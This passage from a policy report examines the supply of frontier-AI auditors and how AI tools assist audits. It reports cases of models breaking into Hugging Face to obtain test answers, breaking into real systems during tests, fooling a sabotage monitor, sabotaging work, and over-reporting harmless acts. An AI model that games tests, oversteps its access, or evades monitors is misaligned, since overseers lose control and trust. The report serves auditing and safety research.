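Missing data was the largest problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change the results. Suppose another 50 applicants in the earlier example did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or about 27%, and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If the tool had instead advanced all 50 women, the ratio would be 1.2. The published figure of 0.8 would not show this range.

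In the real audits, this worst case puts the lower bound below 0.8 for 70% of the ratios. The missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that they had the same mix of sex and race as the other applicants, the share fell to 28%. Even under this milder assumption, many audits can't support a claim that the tool is fair. One auditor nonetheless gave "passes" to tools when the data was missing for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

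#### Who checked the auditors

The city's own reviewers missed many potential problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York state comptroller, who audits public bodies. The city department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential instances.

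The department didn't use its enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. It relied mainly on complaints from the public, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. It has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include staff training and demonstrations of the tools.

The shortage of skill therefore extended to the people who read the audits. An international agency that relied on private auditors would still need its own experts to judge their reports, and a plan for training inspectors should include those experts.

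### Audits of large platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act introduced a similar requirement for much larger companies. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing risks to children, elections and public health.

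The Act has stricter rules than New York's law on who may do the audit. The auditor must have proven expertise in risk management and the necessary technical competence, and must follow professional standards. A firm is ineligible if it has sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous 12 months or has audited it for ten years in a row, and its fees can't depend on the result. The Act does not require a personal licence in algorithm auditing, because no such licence exists.

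Large accounting firms did most of the first round of audits, which platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google and Meta, and KPMG audited TikTok. These firms already had thousands of staff who knew how to test a company's controls, and they could add technical specialists to their teams. The exceptions included X, formerly Twitter, which used the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia, which used Holistic AI, one of the busiest auditors in New York.

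These auditors were willing to criticise clients, and gave several platforms a negative overall opinion. Under the European Commission's rules, failing a single duty can lead to this result. A platform that receives anything other than a clean opinion must explain within a month how it will respond. The published New York audits rarely led to anything comparable, because employers could not pass or fail them.

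The audits were weaker on the Act's vaguer duties. It is easier to check whether a platform has published its terms of service than whether it has taken "reasonable" steps to protect elections. Auditors often had to rely on benchmarks or definitions that the platform supplied. Some reached no conclusion on duties the Commission was already investigating, where the public most needed an opinion. Accounting firms are good at checking that a process exists and that staff follow it, and the first reports show that skill more than any ability to measure harm.

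Because the reports are public, critics and later auditors can learn from them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out that laws don't always require publication, and that secrecy slows the development of shared standards. A law for frontier AI would need to protect more secrets than the Digital Services Act does, but it could still require a public summary of each audit's method and conclusions.

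### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created far greater demand for people. Since May 2018, it has required public authorities, and organisations whose main work involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer advises the organisation, monitors whether it follows the rules, and is the regulator's point of contact. Most officers are employees or contractors of the organisation they monitor, so they are closer to internal auditors than to third parties.

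The GDPR requires data protection officers to have "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices" but doesn't define a qualification. The IAPP, the privacy association that now certifies AI governance staff, estimated in 2019 that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered an officer within a year of the rules taking effect. Because one officer can serve many organisations, there were fewer officers than that, and few do the job full time.

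A 2021 survey for the French labour ministry found that nearly half of France's data protection officers had a background outside both law and computing. Private training and certification for the new role grew, including the IAPP's own.

The quality of the work has been mixed. In a coordinated review that ended in January 2024, European data protection regulators analysed more than 17,000 responses from organisations and data protection officers. Most officers said they had the knowledge they needed, but the regulators also found organisations that had failed to appoint an officer, officers with too little time, money or training, and officers whose other duties created a conflict of interest. In 2020 the Belgian regulator fined a company €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the compliance, risk and audit departments, and so was monitoring decisions made in departments the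 officer managed.

The GDPR is the best evidence that a legal duty can create an occupation quickly, but a law on frontier auditing would be harder to carry out. Under the GDPR, a lawyer or records manager could learn the basics of a published regulation in a few weeks, and organisations did not have to give an outsider access to their secrets.

### Do mandates create a profession or weaken it?

Supporters of early mandates argue that nobody will train for a job that doesn't exist. Firms have little reason to pay for courses or exams until customers need qualified people, and the companies that most need an audit are the least likely to volunteer. The practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues named regulation as an important driver of professionalisation. The GDPR supports the case for early mandates, since hundreds of thousands of organisations would hardly have appointed data protection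 officers voluntarily.

Opponents expect that if audits are required before there are enough auditors, the firms selling the cheapest acceptable reports will benefit. Once those reports are routine, both the firms and their clients have an interest in keeping standards low. New York's experience supports this view. Its audit requirement created a market for about a dozen firms, and some of them sold work with basic statistical flaws.

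American accounting history supports waiting for AI auditing to mature before requiring audits. Congress did not require listed companies to have independent audits until 1933 and 1934, nearly four decades after New York first licensed public accountants and after every state had passed a licensing law, so the mandate expanded an existing profession. But the mandate also followed the stock market crash of 1929, and a government that waits on AI audits may also act only after a disaster.

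The timing of the mandate seems to matter less than its design. New York let employers decide whether the law applied to them, set no qualifications for auditors and checked the results poorly. More auditors would not have fixed these problems. The Digital Services Act also came before a profession of algorithm auditors existed, but the EU names the platforms it covers, sets conditions for the auditors and requires them to report a conclusion. The EU could also draw on accounting firms, though these have fewer people who can evaluate a frontier model than people who can do audits under the Act.

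A mandate for frontier AI would cover few companies, which makes the shortage of auditors more manageable. Suppose a law covers 15 developers and each needs six auditors for three months a year. That is about 23 full-time jobs, or a tenth of the roughly 230 people who learn to run a frontier evaluation each year. Such a law might be feasible soon, although it would need 15 people able to lead an audit, and few of the newly trained could do that. If each developer instead needed a permanent team of 20, the law would require 300 full-time auditors, many of them senior, and would probably produce the weak audits that opponents fear.

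Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to keep demand for audits in line with supply. They want public reports, at least quarterly, on how much audit capacity exists and how good it is. They also warn that impossible requirements encourage corner-cutting. Governments could start by requiring audits of the AI systems they buy for uses such as health and defence. That would create paying customers for auditors without covering every developer at once, but it would miss companies that don't sell to governments, including any that keep their most capable models for internal use.

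The government would serve both aims by requiring a narrow audit first and publishing the date when a deeper one becomes mandatory. Training bodies could plan for that date, and the government could postpone it if reviews of the first audits were as bad as New York's.

### What the law requires of frontier developers now

The EU, California and New York all regulate frontier developers, but none of them requires a regular, independent audit of the whole company like the one Brundage and colleagues propose.

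| Place | Main rules | Outside assessment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can run its own evaluations | Duties since August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| California | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | Developers must disclose their use of outside assessors, but need not have an audit | Since January 2026 |
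| New York State | RAISE Act | Safety and reporting duties, but no required audit | From January 2027 |

Most duties in California's law apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by reporting that. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

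New York's RAISE Act also sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to GLACIS, a company that sells AI compliance services. The act will require large developers to publish their approach to safety and report serious incidents. As of January 2026, the United States had no federal requirement to audit frontier models, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). Miles Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers could also push AI companies to hire independent auditors.

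The EU goes further, although the AI Act itself does not require frontier developers to hire auditors. Most of the leading ones have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call lasting 20 business days) and can't find any. The drafters evidently expected a shortage. The second exception spares developers from having to hire whoever is available, but it also weakens the testing requirement most when evaluators are scarce.

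A separate part of the AI Act requires assessments of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, but these assessments do not amount to audits of frontier developers. For some systems, a notified body, an assessor designated by an EU member state, must check the system before it goes on sale. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes this work as examining technical documents and risk management, with some testing. Suppliers can assess many other systems themselves, including most hiring tools.

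The Commission's own powers come closest to inspection. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can fine a developer that refuses access. Draft rules that the Future of Life Institute (2026) reviewed in April would let evaluators examine a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it. Evaluators could also receive any level of access the developer gives its own employees. To use this access well, the Commission would need people with much the same skills as METR's team inside Anthropic.

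## How fast evaluation bodies have been able to hire

Few organisations have built a team of frontier evaluators from nothing. The fastest known case is Britain's AI Security Institute, which grew from one researcher to more than 100 technical staff in three years.

### Britain's institute, from one researcher to a hundred

The institute began in June 2023 as a taskforce inside a science ministry with about 1,500 civil servants. Only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join that April. The taskforce first measured its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI rather than by headcount. The total was more than 50 years in its September report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023) and 150 years in its second report, published at the end of October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023).

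Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired the taskforce. Early in 2024, he reported 23 technical researchers with a combined 168 years' experience, or about seven years each (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). If the average was the same in autumn 2023, the taskforce had about seven researchers in September and 20 in October.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience |
|---|---|---|
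| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | About 7 (estimate) | Over 50 years |
| October 2023 | About 20 (estimate) | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | |
| Mid-2026 | Over 100 | |

The May 2024 figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the latest figure comes from the institute's website. By these figures, the institute gained about three researchers a month both in its first seven months and from May 2024 to mid-2026, so growth was roughly linear. The team grew more than twentyfold in eight months during its first year, and projecting that rate forward would have greatly overestimated its current size.

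Hiring was uneven in the early months, however. If the estimates are right, nearly 20 researchers joined in the 18 weeks before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and only about three joined in the next three months. A new body can probably hire its founders' contacts quickly, but then it has to find people the founders don't know.

The institute's total staff is harder to establish. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, puts it at roughly 100 employees. The institute's website lists more than 100 technical staff and, separately, teams for policy, operations and strategy, so the total is probably well above 100. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), a minister's written answer to Parliament, put the combined staff of the institute and the ministry's AI policy directorate at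 about 200 officials in February 2024, when the institute had 23 researchers. Using that combined figure as a count of evaluators would have overstated their number several times over.

### What made the British pace possible

The taskforce had unusual political support. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the science secretary. Ollie Ilott, its director, came from the prime minister's private office and had a reputation in the civil service for building teams. In June 2023 several AI companies promised the taskforce early access to their models, which gave researchers a reason to join that few other employers could offer. The AI Security Institute was still using its political access to recruit in August 2026, when its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* mentioned its "direct lines to No. 10".

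The taskforce also recruited directly. Researchers could express interest through a short online form or apply through LinkedIn, and supporters in the field privately urged colleagues to join. Well-known recruits then attracted others. In July 2023 one candidate doubted that the taskforce would ever hire someone like Geoffrey Irving, who led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director seven months later, and Hogarth's announcement invited anyone who wanted to work with him to apply.

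Some early staff didn't have to leave their jobs. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining a professor at Oxford, and two founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment. Outside organisations supplied more labour, including the computer security firm Trail of Bits and ARC Evals, which later became METR. The taskforce had 11 partners by October 2023 and more than 20 by the following February. This got work started quickly, but it means the institute's early output is a poor guide to what its own 20 or so researchers could have done alone.

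Special financial treatment seems to have mattered less. The taskforce had to follow the same Treasury spending controls as the rest of its ministry and conceded that it couldn't compete with AI companies on pay. It called persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest challenge.

### From founding to the first model test

The taskforce presented its first research at the November 2023 summit, a little over four months after it started. It and its partners had prepared ten-minute demonstrations of risks such as misuse and loss of human control. By early February 2024, almost eight months in, it had begun to test AI companies' models before release. The government announced in the March Budget that the institute had run its tests on one such model, so it finished its first pre-release test about nine months after its founding. The institute published its first results in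 May, from tests run in April on models that were already public.

Hiring was only one cause of the delay. The companies had promised access in June 2023, but the taskforce was still working out the arrangements at the end of October. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry might avoid some of this negotiation, though it would still have to agree on how to handle a company's secrets.

An established team can work much faster. In April 2026 the institute published findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. The institute had spent most of the nine months building a team and its tools and getting access to models, which it did not have to repeat for each new model.

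### The other public bodies

Less is known about the size of the British institute's counterparts. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star. If each employee costs $250,000 including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The British institute receives £66 million a year (about $89 million), nearly nine times as much. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, according to *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* in Hürriyet Daily News.

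The European Commission said in May 2024 that its AI Office would employ more than 140 people. They were to include lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators, and safety is only one of the office's responsibilities, so the total is a poor guide to how many people the Commission could send to evaluate a model.

Private bodies are smaller. Miles Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 to develop standards and pilot projects for frontier audits. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage names six colleagues. Kahn reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would support 14 staff for two years. The full $13 million works out at about $464,000 per person per year, covering salaries and all other spending. At that rate, 100 people would cost about $46 million a year.

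### METR can raise money faster than it can find people

METR has been evaluating frontier AI for longer than any of the government bodies, but it had only 35 staff in August 2026, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Beth Barnes founded METR after leaving OpenAI in 2022, so it has added about nine people a year, a quarter of the British institute's rate.

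Barnes wants the team to be many times larger and says METR can raise the money, but a shortage of suitable people limits its growth. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000 at the time. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage restricts which questions the team can study, particularly those about how models reason internally. Parikh would like the whole field to be ten times larger.

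METR may be small partly because it is selective. An organisation that trained newcomers might grow faster than one that looks for people who can already do the work. But a small team of experts has little time to teach, especially when outsiders keep asking for its help. Governments, companies and religious groups have approached METR. In July, OpenAI asked it and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to help investigate how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test it was taking. The six people now working inside Anthropic make up about a sixth of METR's August headcount.

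Evaluation bodies that hold several companies' secrets need security staff as well as researchers, and security staff have well-paid alternatives. In *METR DFIR Role*, a hostile blog post about a METR job advertisement, Ottenheimer (2026) points out that METR had just disclosed the theft of an access key. Someone had used the key to spend about $600,000 in computing credits over three weeks before anyone noticed.

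#### New laws would add to the demand

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires audits of whether AI companies keep their own safety promises. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that a Massachusetts bill would go further, requiring an annual compliance audit and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Nat Purser, AVERI's director of US policy, called continuous auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

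Suppose the Massachusetts rules covered eight developers, each evaluation took six people six weeks, and each annual audit took six people three months. By a rough calculation, the work would require about 32 full-time evaluators, nearly as many people as METR employs in all its roles. If each developer had two models that needed separate evaluations, it would require about 51.

Two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, are drafting a federal bill that would have the government do some of the work while independent auditors build capacity. This would help only if the government could hire evaluators whom private auditors could not, because otherwise both would be competing for the same people.

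### The pay gap

International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, published by Uppsala University. These are estimates, but other evidence supports the upper range. The Star reports that many of the British institute's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. Advertised salaries at evaluation bodies fall in between:

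| Job | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| International weapons inspectors (estimate) | $80,000–$130,000 |
| British institute, staff below senior leaders | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000) |
| METR research scientist, 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR researcher, March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR cyberforensics specialist, September 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |
| Senior frontier engineers (estimate) | $500,000–$3 million |

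The 2024 range is from METR's recruitment site, and the March 2026 range is from METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. Ottenheimer quotes the September range. The jobs differ, so the table is only a rough measure of how fast pay has risen, but the bottom of METR's range for researchers rose by 58% in about two years.

International civil servants usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the pay gap. But an AI inspectorate that paid ordinary international rates would struggle to compete for staff even with nonprofits. Its best-paid inspector would earn about half of METR's lowest advertised salary for a researcher. Weapons inspectorates have mostly avoided this problem because, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, they recruit from fields with few private-sector alternatives.

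Matching METR's pay would not cost much by government standards. Paying 100 inspectors $450,000 instead of $130,000 would add $32 million a year. The British institute's budget suggests that pay rules are the real obstacle. If all of its first 100 technical staff earned the £145,000 maximum, their salaries would come to £14.5 million, or 22% of its annual funding. Doubling those salaries would still leave more than half the budget for everything else. But a ministry that pays one team several times the normal rate will face complaints from the rest of its staff, and so would an international agency whose member states expect a common pay scale.

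Matching the AI companies' salaries does not make up for a lack of shares. 金融界 reports that METR pays about as much as the AI companies but offers no equity. Evaluators may also have to sell shares they already own. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and in May 2026 The Star reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. An inspectorate could let recruits put their shares in a blind trust instead, but they would still have a conflict of interest because they would know which shares they had put in.

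More than 100 technical staff have joined the British institute for much less than they could earn elsewhere. Some describe the job as a "tour of duty". The appeal of public service evidently draws enough people to staff one national institute. It is harder to say whether it would draw enough for several at once, or for an international agency that belongs to no single country.

### People who leave

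People on a "tour of duty" are also expected to go back. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to university work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom the taskforce announced as a research director in October 2023, had moved to a looser collaboration by the following February. Short appointments helped the taskforce start quickly, but they also meant that it had to begin replacing people in its first year.

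The institute's headcounts show only net growth, not these replacements. Suppose a body with 100 evaluators wants to add 35 a year, roughly the British rate. If people stay four years on average, it must hire about 60 a year, and if they stay two years, about 85. In the second case, most new hires would replace people who had left, and experienced staff would spend much of their time training people who would soon leave. A fixed limit on service, like the seven years at the chemical weapons inspectorate, increases turnover further.

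The institute's leaders have changed too. Ilott ran the taskforce in 2023, and Adam Beaumont was the institute's interim director in May 2026. By November it had two new directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023, so the institute has at least kept some of its early expertise.

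Political support can also change quickly. In July 2026 a new government abolished the ministry that housed the institute. Computer Weekly reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, or about three generations of frontier models. The extra £120 million three months later suggests that the institute has kept its backing, but researchers choosing between jobs may still take the ministry's abolition into account.

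### Do new bodies enlarge the pool?

How fast evaluation bodies can hire depends on where their staff come from. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind and Jade Leung left OpenAI, independent evaluation gained two experts, but the companies lost people who had worked on safety. The first researchers at the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce also included people from two AI safety nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Such moves may put people in more useful jobs, but they don't increase the total number of experts.

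New bodies also bring new people into the field. Xander Davies joined the British institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and at 25 he leads a team that tries to break through models' safeguards. The institute also funds outside research and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which ARENA now trains students to use. Other employers benefit from these efforts too, though the benefits take longer to arrive than they would from hiring someone who can already do the work.

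Suppose a new agency hires 50 evaluators: 20 from AI companies, 20 from other evaluation bodies and ten newcomers. The world gains only 30 independent evaluators, because the 20 from other evaluation bodies were already independent. If just five of those 20 came from METR, it would lose a seventh of its staff, probably including people able to lead an audit. The agency's funders would have to count independent evaluators across the whole field to detect such losses, because the agency's own headcount would not reflect them.

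Chris Painter, METR's president, is more optimistic and thinks clear regulation could persuade more company employees to join METR, after which the field could grow very quickly. Regulation would make evaluation a more secure career and give evaluators more influence, which might attract people who already have enough money. But the British institute had a prime minister's support, privileged access to models and a large budget, and still added only about three technical staff a month. Faster growth would probably require hiring many more people who still need training.

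Secondments would relieve some of the competition, because a lender expects to get its people back with new experience. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to create routes for secondments between their institutes. However, a secondment only moves staff temporarily from one body to another, and the lender has to manage without them. A body of 100 could more easily lend six people than METR could.

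## How much of the work AI tools can do

If a new evaluation body can add only a few technical staff a month, it needs to get more work from each of them, and AI tools can help. An evaluator designs a test, builds it, runs it, reads the transcripts (the records of what the model wrote and did), investigates anomalies, interviews the company's staff, judges the evidence and signs the conclusion. AI tools can already do most of the building and running, and a first reading of the transcripts, but people still have to decide what to test and what the results mean.

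### How an automated auditing agent works

In July 2025 Anthropic described three AI agents it had built to audit models. One carried out open-ended investigations, one wrote tests for a behaviour a researcher had named, and one held hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. Three months later the company released Petri, a free tool that also tests models through simulated conversations.

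An audit with Petri starts from a person's hypothesis. In one case Anthropic wanted to know when a model would report an employer's wrongdoing on its own initiative. The audit runs in five steps:

1. The researcher writes a short instruction in plain language, describing the situation and the behaviour to test.
2. A language model called the auditor plans the scenario. It invents a company, gives the target model a routine job, such as summarising documents for a meeting, and hides evidence of wrongdoing deep among the files.
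3. The auditor sends messages to the target and makes up a realistic result whenever the target uses a tool, such as a file search. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different approach.
4. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception.
5. Petri summarises the results and picks out the most worrying transcripts for the researcher to read.

The researcher can then change one detail and run the audit again. Anthropic found that models reported wrongdoing more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Petri saves researchers from having to build the simulated company themselves, and Anthropic says they can use it to test a hypothesis with "only minutes of hands-on effort".

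Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) works on a larger scale, with 181 instructions. Two auditor models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, produce 362 transcripts for each target. Three judge models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then each score every transcript, which gives 1,086 sets of scores.

### Designing and building tests

People still come up with most of the test scenarios. For a 2026 study of harmful behaviour by AI agents, Anthropic's researchers wrote the scenarios, ran them with Petri and read the transcripts themselves. An auditing agent can produce many variations on an idea, but it may never reach a situation that its users haven't considered.

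In September 2026 Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet, but it has since added one.

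AI tools do better at building a test once someone has specified what to measure. In 88% of runs, Anthropic's 2025 test-writing agent produced tests that distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. Most of its failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

General coding assistants are less reliable. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they could write evaluations of 20 AI agents, including one for hotel searches and one for medical documents. On the first attempt, 17.5% of the evaluations ran and gave a meaningful result. This rose to 65% when the assistants used EvalAgent, which gives them written guidance on evaluation, reusable code and current software documentation.

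Some of the failures would be easy to miss. For example, assistants planned to judge the meaning of an agent's answers, then wrote code that only counted keywords. *EvalBuilder* (2026) tests whether AI agents can make cheaper versions of expensive benchmarks. It identifies checking the quality of these versions as the main challenge, because this often takes substantial human expertise.

### Reading transcripts and investigating anomalies

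Software can run a finished test and score the results with little help. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared how well people and AI agents work out how unfamiliar software works. The researchers used an automated grader to score 630 write-ups from AI agents on seven points each, or 4,410 points in all. They checked a sample by hand, and the results supported using the grader for the rest.

Anthropic's search for further break-ins was far larger. An automated scan checked about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. One person reading a transcript a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to get through the flagged transcripts. But an earlier AI search had missed a set of tests with internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained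 the fourth incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

AI tools also speed up investigations. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI gave Redwood Research and METR more than a thousand transcripts and unusually high usage limits on its models to analyse them. About 1,200 AI agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. METR took no payment for the investigation but estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models (METR, 2026).

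People still have to decide which explanations to doubt. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly called the internet a simulation. Researchers later edited the evidence in the transcript of the most serious incident and reran the model from that point. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased, and that the company should not have made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

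### Interviews, judgement and signature

Interviews are still human work. An AI tool could draft questions and compare the answers with company records, but an engineer who wants to raise a concern in confidence will probably want to speak to a person.

AI tools can comment on arguments about risk. For example, Anthropic's August risk report includes Claude's review of the company's case that the risk from misalignment is low. Such a review may catch gaps in the logic, but it is not independent. Jurkovic and colleagues signed METR's review of the same case, so readers know who is responsible for it.

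Automated scores also need interpretation. In a simulated version of Anthropic's most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke harmful actions.

### How often agents find a planted flaw

Researchers can measure an agent's detection rate in the same way that examiners could test human auditors, by planting flaws in models:

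| Auditor | Task | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| One investigator agent (2025) | One model with a hidden aim | 13% of attempts |
| Many investigator agents, findings combined (2025) | The same model | 42% of attempts |
| Conversation agent (2025) | Ten planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench agent, chat only (2026) | 56 models with hidden behaviours | About 37% |
| AuditBench agent, best tools (2026) | The same 56 models | Over 50% |
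| Petri agent alone (2026) | Three saboteurs among five models | 1 of 3 |
| Petri agent with a human auditor (2026) | The same five models | 3 of 3 |

Three of the four human teams that investigated the model with the hidden aim identified that aim, though they had up to three days. Newer models now outperform those the agents in the table used, so today's tools probably do better.

The *AuditBench* rates come from a generous scoring rule. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) let the agent name up to ten possible behaviours and counted the audit as a success if any was right, so a successful audit could include nine false leads. The agent easily found behaviours that appear in almost every answer, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on context, such as a secret loyalty. Better tools did not always help, because the agent often tried a useful one only five to ten times before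 going back to ordinary conversation.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a person can add to what AI tools do. The researchers trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They mixed these with two harmless versions and ran Anthropic's internal version of Petri, which produced about 2,100 transcripts.

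The agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had correctly flagged incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it lost this evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. A human auditor read some of the highest-scoring transcripts and correctly classified all five models within two hours. This is encouraging, but the saboteurs were not trying to escape detection, and five models are too few to estimate an error rate reliably.

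### Why auditors can't rely on the tools alone

An audit can fail if the auditing model and the audited model make the same mistakes. Two AI judges that each miss 20% of serious cases will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but the full 20% if they always miss the same cases. Two models from one company probably share more mistakes than two from different companies, which is a good reason to use judges from several companies, as Petri 2.0 does.

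Anthropic has a monitor that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and recklessness, and a model from the same family misled it. Anthropic tested the monitor on the most serious incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning had led it to treat the environment as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Another company's model might have made the same mistake, so auditors should also have at least one judge that is given only the audited model's actions.

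Inspectors may also depend on tools from the companies they inspect. Britain's AI Security Institute has made Petri, which Anthropic developed, a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see its results as neutral. Anyone can examine Petri's code, but the tool needs a language model to act as the auditor, and the strongest models come from the companies under inspection.

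METR and Redwood used OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI and warned that doing so could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. A company could also restrict access to its models in the middle of an inspection. An inspectorate could protect itself by keeping a freely downloadable model on its own computers, even if that model were a weaker auditor.

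An auditor model's safety training can also interfere with an audit. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes a tool for auditing AI agents, reports that existing auditors may refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw out harmful behaviour, which makes the target look safer than it is. A target may also behave better when it recognises a test than in ordinary use.

Someone has to answer for an audit that is wrong. An oversight body can question the person who signed it or revoke their certificate, but it cannot discipline software. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to automate procedures wherever feasible, which would make audits easier to repeat and allow continuous monitoring, but would still let auditors choose their methods and change the scope when new issues emerge.

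The auditor who signs off should also know what the tools might have missed. One check is to read a random sample of the transcripts that the AI judge did not flag. If a random sample of 300 contains no serious case, the auditor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unflagged transcripts contain one, provided the readers would recognise it.

### How much time the tools save

Few researchers have measured how many hours AI tools save. In the saboteur experiment, reading all 2,100 transcripts at five minutes each would have taken 175 hours, whereas the human auditor needed two hours. The table extends this comparison to a whole evaluation. All its figures except the 175 hours are assumptions. The reading time with AI tools includes 25 hours for a random sample of 300 transcripts.

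| Task | What AI tools do | What people do | Hours without tools | Hours with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the test | Suggest variations | Choose what to test | 60 | 50 |
| Building it | Write most of the code and scenarios | Check that it measures the right thing | 120 | 40 |
| Running it | Almost everything | Deal with failures | 40 | 5 |
| Reading transcripts | Read and score all of them | Read the worst and a random sample | 175 | 30 |
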